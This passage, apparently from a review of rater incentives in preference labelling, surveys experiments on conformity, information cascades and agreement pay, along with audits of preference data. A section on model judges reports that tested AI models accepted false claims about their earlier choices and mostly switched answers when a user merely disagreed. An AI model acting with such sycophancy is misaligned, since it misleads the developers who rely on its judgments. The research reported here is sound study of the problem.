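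The researchers counted a player as following a level if their choices over five rounds were, on average, less than 10 points from that level's prediction. They treated equilibrium as one of the levels. On this scale, the two signals are 100 points apart.

| Weight on matching (r) | Followed a level, with a private signal | Followed a level, with everything public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5–8% | 5–6% |
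| 0.5 | 12–13% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 8–12% | 64–65% |
| 0.95 | 19–21% | 86–91% |

Level-k reasoning described most players only when matching was nearly all that counted and nobody had private information. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that private information makes the task too complicated. In the classic game, a player only has to imagine others guessing around 50. With private signals, a player has to estimate what each of the others has seen and how they will interpret it, and many people probably use a rule of thumb instead.

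One such rule is to treat other people's private signals as identical to one's own. In the treatment where players tried to match the others' full average, someone who does this gives both signals equal weight however many steps they think ahead, which is the same as honest reporting. Of the 27 cases in that treatment in which a player followed any level, 17 fit this pattern. Cornand and Heinemann found the same mistake when they asked players about their partners.

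At r = 0.5 in the same treatment, the average choice was within about 2 points of equilibrium, but individual choices were typically about 40 points away from it. The average was close because choices above and below equilibrium happened to balance, and few players had reasoned their way to it. The exact figures are uncertain because the treatment had only 19 people, but they are a reason not to assign a typical level to a team of raters. Ratings resemble the treatments with private signals more than those without, so level-k theory predicts the direction in which a team's labels will shift better than it predicts what one rater will do.

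### Players who choose how much matching matters

In the experiments so far, the experimenter set r. Raters have some influence over it, for instance when they decide whether to try for a bonus for agreement. *Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2021) reports an experiment in which players set r themselves. The 252 participants played in fixed groups of six. At the start of each round, each player chose how much of their score would depend on matching the group's average choice, with the rest depending on closeness to a hidden number. They then saw two signals and picked a number.

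In theory, fully rational players should choose to be scored only on matching whenever there is a public cue. All the signals contain errors, so nobody can guess the hidden number exactly, but everyone can match perfectly by reporting the cue. The hidden number would then influence reports only through the cue.

Real players stopped well short of that. When the cue and the private signal were equally precise, they put an average weight of 0.63 on matching. When both signals were private, so that the group had no shared cue, the average was 0.35. Each treatment had only six groups, and the difference just misses the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.055).

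Boun My and colleagues also asked players for their best estimate of the hidden number and paid them for its accuracy. This let them compare what people believe with what they report when they are paid to match others, which preference data rarely allows. They took the method from Baeriswyl and Cornand, whose earlier experiments had also found that players overreact to public information. The overreaction is the extra weight players give the cue in their report compared with their own estimate.

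| Precision of the two signals | Weight chosen for matching | Most accurate weight on the cue | Weight on the cue in players' own estimates | Weight on the cue in their reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 8 times as precise | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cue twice as precise | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Equal | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Private signal twice as precise | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
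| Private signal 8 times as precise | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

In every row, players gave the cue more weight in their reports than in their own estimates. The gap was largest, at 0.22, when the private signal was twice as precise as the cue. These players knew that their private signal was better and relied on it more in their estimates, but still gave the cue more than half the weight in their reports.

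Players cared much less about matching when their private signal was eight times as precise as the cue. The researchers explain this with a simple model of a player who can't predict the others and assumes they will choose at random. In groups of six, this player prefers to be scored on accuracy once the private signal is more than about 4.4 times as precise as the cue. However, results varied widely in this treatment, with the six groups' averages ranging from 0 to 0.79.

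People also underused their private information when it was much better than the cue. When the private signal was eight times as precise, the cue deserved a weight of 0.11 on precision alone, but players gave it 0.43. In equilibrium, players who cared as much about matching would have given it only 0.17. Limited reasoning about others usually protects private judgment, but here people relied on the cue more than equilibrium players would have. Much of the excess was already present in their own estimates, where they gave the cue a weight of 0.30. The players seem to have underrated the quality of their own information, and an expert rater who does the same would defer too much even without being paid for agreement.

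### Language models as players and opponents

AI models now also work as raters, so it matters how they play these games and how people expect them to play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-person version of the two-thirds game, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who picked 0 rose from 4% to 15%, and most of those who picked 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason their way to 0 or to cooperate by sharing the prize.

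The students misjudged these models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both picked 50, which any lower number would have beaten. Part of the students' shift may also have come from practice, since they always faced people first. One session began with the human version of this game, so its players had the least practice. Without that session, the gap in average guesses shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The experiment still suggests that a person's report can depend on who they think will be compared with them. A rater scored on agreement with an AI grader would then be trying to predict the grader's judgments, and could get them wrong.

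Later models have played closer to equilibrium. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed about 18 where people guessed about 37. A guess of 18 lies between levels 2 and 3.

Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, spread the guesses out more like people's, but people's guesses vary because some reason more deeply than others, and the models' didn't. Teo concluded that a model learns a fixed level of reasoning for a familiar type of game, and that the level depends on the model's size. The models also failed to adjust as a repeated game went on. When players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, people's contributions usually decline over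 the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. If models also use a fixed level of reasoning when rating, copies of one model on a panel would all tend to lean towards the expected majority to the same degree, without the variety of a human panel.

A model's level in the classic game may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) reworded seven economic tasks, including a beauty contest, without changing the payoffs. They fitted a description of each model's behaviour to some wordings and tested it on others. These descriptions often predicted behaviour under a new wording less well than descriptions fitted to that wording. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, was more consistent than the other four. All three studies tested models that are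 now well behind the best, and none made a model weigh a private signal against a public cue, so they can't show whether an AI rater that spots an error would keep quiet about it to match a majority.

### What carries over to rating work

Because people's reasoning about others is limited, their votes still reflect some of their private judgment. In the previous section's example of all-or-nothing pay for matching, three steps of reasoning cut the share of votes for the better-liked answer, B, from 36% to almost nothing. Most people in these experiments went no further than level 1, and if raters also stop there, B still gets 24% of the votes.

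That protection could wear off if raters see how the group voted after every batch. Nagel's players approached 0 without reasoning more deeply, because each new average gave them a lower starting point. In the first twelve sessions of Cornand and Heinemann's experiment, choices also drifted towards the cue when only matching counted, and the weight on the private signal fell from 0.33 to 0.23 within ten rounds. Choices didn't drift when accuracy counted for half the score or more. Paying partly for accuracy seems to keep reports from drifting.

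A developer can weaken the matching motive, for instance by comparing some labels with trusted answers. The largest gain comes from moving away from pure matching. In those same sessions, lowering r from 1 (pure matching) to 0.5 raised the weight on the private signal from 0.23 to 0.44, while lowering it further to 0.25 added only 0.04.

Developers can also partly control how precise raters' private information is. Raters with more time, better tools or relevant expertise would have better private signals. In Boun My and colleagues' experiment, making the private signal eight times as precise as the cue, instead of equally precise, raised its weight in reports from 0.37 to 0.57. Since people underrate precise information, telling raters how reliable their own checks have been may also help.

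These games also differ from rating in other ways. In the laboratory, the cue's errors were as likely to be too high as too low. When people rate answers, fluency and length can systematically favour the worse one, so giving these cues the same weight could do more damage. Players also knew which information was shared and had some idea how precise it was, whereas a rater has to guess what others have noticed.

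The players received their private signals without having to work for them, so these experiments can't show whether paying people to agree makes them check less. Players also usually learned the hidden number after each round, while raters seldom find out which answer was better. The players had no supervisor to please or contract to lose.

The measured weights also don't show how many preference labels would change, since most raters choose between two answers and don't pick a number.

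## Experiments that paid people for agreeing

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested paying people for agreement when they chose between two options, one of which was correct. A random draw determined the correct option, and each participant received a private signal about which one it was. The participants then announced their decisions one at a time in a random order, so each person knew what everyone before them had decided.

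Hung and Plott compared three ways of paying for these decisions. Some people earned money if their own decision was right, and others if the majority of their group was right. A third set earned more for matching the majority than for being right. Hung and Plott had in mind proceedings that give people an incentive to make their reports conform to those of others.

### Copying the people who went first

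An information cascade is a run of decisions in which people ignore their own signals and copy earlier decisions. Suppose each signal is right two-thirds of the time. The first two people say A, but the third person's signal points to B. The earlier decisions suggest two signals for A, against the third person's one for B. That makes A twice as likely as B, so a person who wants to be right should say A. The third person would say A with either signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice. From then on, the decisions add no information.

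People don't always copy when the evidence favours it. *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) reviewed earlier experiments, including the 1997 study by Anderson and Holt that Hung and Plott set out to replicate. In that study, when earlier decisions outweighed a person's own signal, people followed those decisions over their own signal 73% of the time.

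Hung and Plott found cascades again when they paid people for their own accuracy. Paying people for the majority's accuracy sharply reduced cascades, while paying them for conformity produced substantial ones.

The table shows how much information a group could lose. The figures are theoretical, not Hung and Plott's results. They are for ten people whose signals are right two-thirds of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties.

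| What people are paid for | What each person does | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Being right | Copies once the earlier decisions outweigh their own signal | 79% |
| The majority being right | Announces their own signal | 86% |
| Matching the majority | Copies the first person | 67% |

When people are paid for being right, copying helps the copier, because their own signal is right only 67% of the time, but it hurts those who come later, who never learn what that signal was. When they are paid for matching, copying the first person is an equilibrium, just as voting for the longer answer was under output agreement. A data buyer would then see ten identical labels that together are only as accurate as one.

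Cascades also appeared when people earned nothing for agreeing, so seeing earlier decisions is enough to make people set their own evidence aside. A data company can prevent this by hiding other raters' labels, but raters can still try to guess them.

### Adding a payment for each match

Drehmann and colleagues measured the effect of rewarding agreement when people already have a reason to copy each other. In their internet experiment, groups of 20 chose in turn between two investments. Investment A had a 55% chance of being the successful one, and each player got a private tip that was right 60% of the time. Choosing correctly earned 10 lottery tickets. In some groups, players also earned 0.4 or 1 ticket for every other member who made the same choice. At the higher rate, players in a group that agreed completely each earned 19 tickets for agreeing, nearly twice the 10 they could earn for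 being right.

| Tickets per match | Groups | Average number of runs of identical choices | Correlation between the early lead after two players and the final majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 9.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 8.6 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.86 |

At the higher rate, the first two players usually settled which investment would win, and the tips the other 18 received had little influence. Only six groups played at this rate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The lower rate had a much smaller effect, even though complete agreement was still worth 7.6 tickets.

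Without agreement pay, players relied on their own tips more than they should have under the theory. When the earlier choices outweighed their tip, they followed those choices only 34% of the time. Among 267 management consultants who took part separately, the figure was 16%. Relying on their own tips made individual players somewhat less accurate, but the group's choices reflected more private information as a result.

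Another treatment paid 0.4 tickets only for matches with people who chose later. The final splits didn't differ significantly from those in groups that weren't paid for agreeing. Drehmann and colleagues concluded that players mostly reacted to the choices they could see and ignored the ones still to come. Raters who can't see their colleagues' labels might therefore conform less than these players did, unless they can predict those labels well.

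### Paying for accuracy when people can see the group's view

A person may also announce a weak signal to help those who come later. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, tested this with two parallel sequences of players. Everyone earned €1 for a correct guess, but later players saw the guesses from only one sequence. When the case for copying was moderately weak, players whose guesses were visible went against their own signals less often than players whose guesses stayed private. When it was strong, both groups copied equally often. The gap was larger in a second experiment, in which players learned after each game what signals the visible players had received.

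This helps explain why paying people for group accuracy reduced cascades, since it added a financial reason to do what some people already did without it. Raters might also report more of what they find if they know someone will combine their labels with other people's.

*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) compared individual and group pay in a task that did not reward agreement. The 141 participants, in 23 groups, answered questions about places in London by moving a dot on a phone or tablet. Each person answered every question twice. On some questions, they saw a star at the average of the group's first answers before giving their second. Participants earned entries in a prize draw for accuracy, measured on either their own answer or the group's average.

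When people were paid for their own accuracy, the star drew their answers together and made the group's average less accurate. Bazazi and colleagues put the probability that these effects were real at more than 99%. With group pay, the evidence was weak, with probabilities of 73% for the narrower spread of answers and 69% for the larger error. The researchers reported the two sets of effects separately, and this difference in the strength of the evidence doesn't establish that the pay rule changed the star's effect.

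People playing for their own accuracy had good reason to use the star, because it contained information from the whole group. It is less clear why the average got worse. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the star, the average would have stayed the same. The people who knew the answer may have yielded more than the others, as the checkers do in the fluent-error example. Or the star may have kept people from improving on their first answers.

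*The power of social influence*, a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, cites contrary evidence from Andersson and colleagues, who found that individual incentives reduced conformity in predictions of stock prices. The findings may be compatible, because Bazazi and colleagues compared individual pay with group pay rather than with no pay. For a developer, the risk is that raters paid for accuracy may still stop giving independent labels once they can see the group's view.

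### Possible punishment and possible reward

Raters may also worry about standing out. *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2025) studied groups whose members knew that an outside evaluator would look at their choices and single out one member. The person singled out lost money in some treatments and gained money in others.

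A simple case from their model shows why this difference matters. Two members of a group of three have chosen A, and the third is deciding between A and B. The evaluator will punish one member who chose the option the evaluator dislikes. If all three chose the same option, the evaluator will punish one of them at random. The third member therefore has a one-third chance of being punished if they choose A. If they choose B, they will certainly be punished if the evaluator prefers A, and won't be if the evaluator prefers B. So B is safer only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the evaluator prefers it.

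If the evaluator instead rewards one member who chose the option the evaluator prefers, choosing A gives the third member a one-third chance of the reward, and choosing B wins it whenever the evaluator prefers B. The third member should then choose B if they think there is more than a one-third chance that the evaluator prefers it. Someone who has no idea what the evaluator thinks should join the majority to avoid punishment but oppose it to win a reward.

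The experiments covered difficult factual questions, preferences between paintings, and a creative task in which people made and published colours. To detect conformity, Dvorak and colleagues had to know what each person would have chosen alone. Asking the same question twice might have made people stick to their first answer to be consistent, so for facts and paintings the researchers predicted each choice from the person's other choices. For example, someone who prefers the first painting to the second, and the second to the third, should prefer the first to the third.

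In all three tasks, possible punishment increased conformity and possible reward increased anticonformity, meaning moves away from what the others had chosen. Strong anticonformity was rare, and only a minority of people in the reward treatments showed it. Conformity was highest on the factual questions. Some of it was probably sensible, since seeing several others give the same answer is a reason to think it is correct. This explanation fits the paintings less well, because taste in art has no correct answer. Preference labels for matters of style could therefore shift under social pressure too.

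Dropping the rater whose labels look worst resembles the punishment treatment, while giving a prize to the best rater in a group resembles the reward treatment. Neither guarantees honest labels, because a rater hoping for a prize may oppose an answer they privately think is better. Unlike a single prize, a bonus for everyone who matches the majority encourages conformity. The predictions also assume that raters don't know the evaluator's taste. If they do, they do best to follow it under either treatment.

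### Penalties for disagreement that improved accuracy

Agreement pay has also made raters more accurate, despite the apparent harm described so far. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial incentive schemes for workers recruited through an online labour market to do content analysis, which involves answering set questions about a piece of material. The two schemes that improved accuracy the most were a penalty for disagreeing with other workers and the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

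Both schemes combined money with a reason to think about how other workers would answer. The remaining schemes generally had weak effects.

One explanation is that the majority was usually right. Workers did better than chance overall, and when most people lean towards the correct answer, a worker trying to match them should choose it too. But accuracy varied considerably with task difficulty, so the majority was probably more reliable on some questions than on others.

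Workers may also have put in more effort, which is compatible with the first explanation. A worker who can't see other people's answers has to predict them, and if the others have probably read the material, the best way to do that is to read it too. The weak effects of most other schemes suggest that a general appeal or incentive to do well wasn't enough. But accuracy scores alone can't distinguish workers who read more carefully from workers who set aside an unusual opinion that happened to be wrong.

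Workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States under every incentive scheme. If most of a rating team lacks the language skills or background knowledge for a task, paying its members to agree won't give them those skills or that knowledge.

### When matching others rewards careful work

A short calculation shows when agreement pay encourages effort. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a rater earns $1 for matching another rater whose answer they can't see. A careful rater is right with probability a, the other rater is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. They match if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m). Someone who answers at random matches half the time. Checking carefully and reporting honestly therefore increases expected pay, in dollars, by

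(2a − 1) × (2m − 1) / 2

For a careful rater who is right 80% of the time, the gain depends heavily on the other raters.

| Chance that the other rater is right | Gain when paid for matching | Gain when paid for being right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 cents | 30 cents |
| 60% | 6 cents | 30 cents |
| 50% | 0 cents | 30 cents |
| 30% | −12 cents | 30 cents |

Paying raters for agreement rewards careful, honest work when they expect most others to reach the right answer. But when they expect most others to miss what they have found, as in the fluent-error example, they earn more by reporting the answer they believe is wrong.

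In Hung and Plott's experiment, people's private signals were usually right, yet pay for conformity still led them to ignore those signals. Participants could see earlier decisions, so they could match the majority without using their own signals. They also received the signals without having to work for them, so the pay couldn't encourage more effort. Agreement pay is therefore also more likely to help when raters can't see each other's labels or predict them from a cue such as length.

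Even when agreement pay raises average accuracy, it can lower accuracy on the hardest items. Suppose a batch has 90 ordinary pairs of answers and 10 in which the more fluent answer hides an error. Agreement pay makes raters more careful, which raises their accuracy on the ordinary pairs from 70% to 80%. On the other 10, some raters who find the error choose the fluent answer anyway because they expect to be outvoted, and accuracy falls from 30% to 10%. Accuracy across the whole batch rises from 66% to 73%, so the pay rule looks successful, but a reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour the hidden errors more strongly than one trained on labels collected without agreement pay.

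A developer could look for this pattern using items with known right answers. Raters whose pay doesn't depend on agreement would label the items first, to show where the majority tends to go wrong. A second group, paid for agreeing, would then label the same items. The developer would compare the two groups' accuracy separately on the items the first group's majority got right and the ones it got wrong.

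## Raters' accounts and audits of preference data

Some raters say they submit answers they believe are wrong because they fear losing work. In Vice's *Underpaid Workers Are Being Forced to Train Biased AI on Mechanical Turk*, a woman using the name Sarah describes labeling data for two platforms, Clickworker and Lionbridge. She sometimes gives answers she thinks are wrong because her real opinion would get her bad scores and get her removed from the job. "I will just do what they want me to do," she said.

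Clickworker's marketing manager confirmed part of Sarah's account, telling Vice that three or more workers usually answer the same question and that software compares their answers and treats the majority answer as correct. Sarah also said that workers whose answers differ too much from everyone else's may get banned.

Even a small risk of a ban can outweigh the pay for a task. Suppose a task pays 10 cents, and one unusual answer adds a 0.1% chance of being banned and losing $500 in future work. That answer costs the worker 50 cents on average, five times the pay. Sarah lives in a politically repressive country and depends on this income.

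Her account shows that the motive to predict approval exists in paid rating work, but a handful of interviews can't show how common it is. Unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and some of the people Vice approached cited non-disclosure agreements. Nobody checked whether Sarah's private answers were better than the majority's. The closest she came to comparing chatbot answers was rating the short answers that search engines display above their results.

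### How buyers recognise good work

In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 of the people who set such rules. These requesters post tasks on labor platforms to build or test AI systems. Most worked in research, and 46 had used Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The requesters knew little about the workers they hired, so they relied on indirect signs of quality.

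Some requesters treated the most common label as correct and rejected submissions that didn't match it, which gives workers a reason to predict each other's labels. Others compared submissions with answers they had written themselves. This rewards accuracy if those answers are right, but on matters of taste it rewards predicting the requester's answer, as in Prendergast's model.

Requesters also looked for unusually fast work, repeated clicks on the same option and failed attention checks. These methods can catch someone who clicks at random, but not someone who reads both answers closely and then picks the one they expect most raters to choose.

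Many requesters also filtered workers by approval rating, a score based on how often earlier requesters accepted their work. One set the minimum at 98% and another at 99%. At 99%, a worker with 1,000 completed tasks can have at most ten rejections. Suppose that on 2% of tasks this worker notices something most others miss, and requesters reject the minority answer each time. The worker's rating falls to 98%, which shuts them out of the stricter requester's tasks. A requester who rejects minority answers can therefore affect how a worker answers for other requesters.

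Rothschild and colleagues can't say how common each practice is, because students recruited the requesters partly through their own professional networks.

An early example of screening raters by agreement in chatbot training is the InstructGPT team's soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. A candidate whose honest rankings matched the researchers' 72% of the time could reach the cutoff by correctly guessing the researchers' choice on one in nine of the items where they disagreed. But a hiring test gives people no reason to keep guessing afterwards, unless they expect further checks.

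### Accounts from people who rate chatbots

For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen annotators, many of whom trained chatbots. A woman in Texas, whom he calls Anna, compared pairs of replies from Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot. She earned about $14 an hour, plus bonuses for high productivity. She was supposed to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness. She often had to choose between two bad replies and explain her choice in writing.

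Anna mentioned no penalty for disagreeing with other raters. Another chatbot rater could use whatever criteria she wanted. The reported threat of a ban for a wrong guess concerned other work, such as labeling clothes in photographs under a 43-page rulebook. Rating chatbots may therefore put less pressure on people to conform than labeling images does, though these are only a few accounts.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a later report by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives more evidence on whether raters can do careful work. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union campaigns for these workers,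 and the people who responded may not be typical. Still, raters without enough time or training would find fewer errors and have to rely more on cues such as fluency and length.

Some raters let another AI model judge for them. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) summarises a 404 Media report that OpenAI uses human trainers much as Google uses people to rate search results. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who reportedly lost this work for using AI tools. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts.

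The labels these shortcuts produce can pass quality checks. One Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he was using ChatGPT to score another chatbot's responses on seven criteria, and that it earned him high marks for quality. Such labels record the AI tool's ratings. If many raters consult the same tool, they will agree more often.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Audits examine the labels themselves and can show whether a public cue has influenced them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of a confident tone by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The results below exclude refusals.

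| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers less than a third as often. Even if every mark was right, the crowdworkers caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. These percentages are rough because the 300 answers were split among five styles, leaving only about 60 of each, and because the researchers who checked them were testing their own hypothesis.

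A separate group scored the answers for overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment in the same study, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did.

These results probably reflect sincere mistakes. The people scoring quality were told to use their own judgment and to consider how happy they personally would be with each answer. Everyone earned a fixed fee, with no bonus for agreement. These raters resemble the 70% in the fluent-error example who judge by how the answers read. They may still have felt some pressure to please, because only people with a 100% approval record could take part.

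Overall impressions also seem to have affected the error marks. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A rater's reaction to one quality can therefore affect their report of another, even when they aren't thinking about what other people will say.

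### Harm ratings and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues, who studied repeated ratings in the PRISM dataset, also audited PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, on a scale up to 100.

In 281 comparisons of two differently worded versions of the same request, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The comparisons covered only three pairs of requests, and a single researcher decided how the pairs should compare, so the exact rate may not apply to other material.

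The researchers then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

The random sets contained as many scores as the theme did. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied about as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers treated a lower ratio as a sign of more stable preferences.

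Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. To see whether this would change a dataset, the researchers simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request. They counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

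The paper's main result is that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. That matches the count of 17 only if the dataset has about 91 requests. If it has about 150, 18.6% matches the two counts combined, and removing the inconsistent raters changes the verdict for only about 11%. Taking the majority from any half of the raters would also change some borderline verdicts by chance.

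A high ratio may not mean that a rater is unreliable, because requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes between a request for self-harm methods and a request for help avoiding them will have widely spread scores on that theme, while one who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm will look consistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm.

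Every rater can see the topic of a request, so the second rater may be giving the score they expect everyone else to give. Removing raters with high ratios could therefore remove careful judges and keep people who predict approval. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Swapped choices

If labels alone can't reveal a rater's motive, a developer might ask raters to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about those explanations. It adapts a psychology experiment on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has switched what they chose.

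Fifty people recruited through the platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected answer, and participants were asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed only the rejected answer, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In one case, a participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page swapped in the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

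The written explanations suggest that people remembered more than the 91% figure implies.

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave only general praise or reasons | 35.5% |

Participants clearly adopted the swapped answer in only about a fifth of cases. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

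Those nine may have seen the problem and kept quiet. Workers on Prolific had an incentive to do so, because the study required an approval rating of at least 95% and objecting might have seemed risky. They may also have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or become suspicious only when they read the questionnaire. Wu argues that it doesn't matter to a developer which explanation is right, because the record is the same in each case. It does matter for choosing a remedy, because protection from penalties would help only the people who had noticed.

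The swaps happened after participants had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that their original choices were wrong. Ordinary rating projects don't secretly swap answers, and many keep both answers on the screen. The participants may not have had strong views, since they picked the same answer as the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. But the experiment shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of why someone chose an answer. A rater who voted with the expected majority could give equally plausible reasons.

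### Errors that accuracy scores miss

Wu also tested whether developers who check a reward model's accuracy would notice bad labels. He trained two reward models on the Anthropic dataset after reversing a random share of the labels, then tested them on unaltered labels. With 10% of the training labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, even though it ranked the answers differently in 11% of the test pairs. As the share of reversed labels rose to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score grew from 0.16 to 0.29.

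The damage depended heavily on which labels he reversed. Reversing labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences changed the smaller model's preference on 23% of test pairs, while reversing them on the 30% with the smallest differences changed it on 40%. Close pairs are also where paying raters for agreement may change the most votes.

A consistent bias would be even harder to detect than random reversals. If raters favour the fluent answer in both the training and the test labels, a reward model that learns this bias will predict the test labels well. Its accuracy can stay high, or even rise, while its scores become a worse measure of judged quality.

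### Model judges

An AI model working as a rater doesn't depend on the work for income, but it can still change its answer to match what a user wants. Wu tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, all now well behind the best. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to explain.

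When the models could still read their own earlier reasoning, nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Four models accepted it significantly more often when they had stated only a choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

The models were much more likely to switch answers when a user disagreed with them. In another condition, the user correctly stated the model's choice, called the other answer "much better" and asked the model to reconsider. The median switching rate was 91.4% across the 13 models for which this test ran correctly. The user gave no new argument, so the models had little reason to switch except the user's opinion. This is sycophancy, a tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear.

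That is closer to predicted approval than anything in the audits of human labels. But the test doesn't show that a model guesses preferences nobody has stated. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping hints of the preferred answer out of the judge's instructions.

Model judges react to cues unrelated to merit. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Google guidance about judges that favour longer answers, respond to the order of options and give too much weight to grammar or formatting. They may also score answers from related models more highly. A panel of similar judges could share all these biases.

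Newer judges can also contradict themselves. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether answers broke particular rules. When Claude Haiku 5.5 considered only a rule about regulated advice, it decided that advice to give a 10-year-old melatonin broke that rule. When it checked the same answer against a larger set containing the rule, it found no violation. Most inconsistencies went in this direction, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. A judge could show this pattern without predicting anyone's approval.

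### Beliefs about what the model can do

A rater may also be predicting how the trained model will behave. Suppose one video shows a car on a fast road along a cliff, and another shows it on a slow road inland. Even if the driving in the first video is better, a rater who expects the trained car to be clumsy may choose the second so that the car doesn't learn to drive near cliffs.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether raters' beliefs about a car's driving ability affect their preference labels. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving, both legal.

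The final analysis covered 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. The group that saw neither video didn't differ significantly from the other two. The researchers used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on less certain choices is unknown.

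Predictions of this kind can improve training. Dandekar and colleagues used labels from simulated raters to train an agent to cross a grid with a cliff. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels from raters who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed perfect control. When the agent did have perfect control, labels from raters who assumed it led to the best result.

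A label can differ from the rater's opinion of the two examples even if the rater isn't trying to please anyone. An auditor who found such a difference would still need to know what the rater was predicting.

### Separating judgment from prediction

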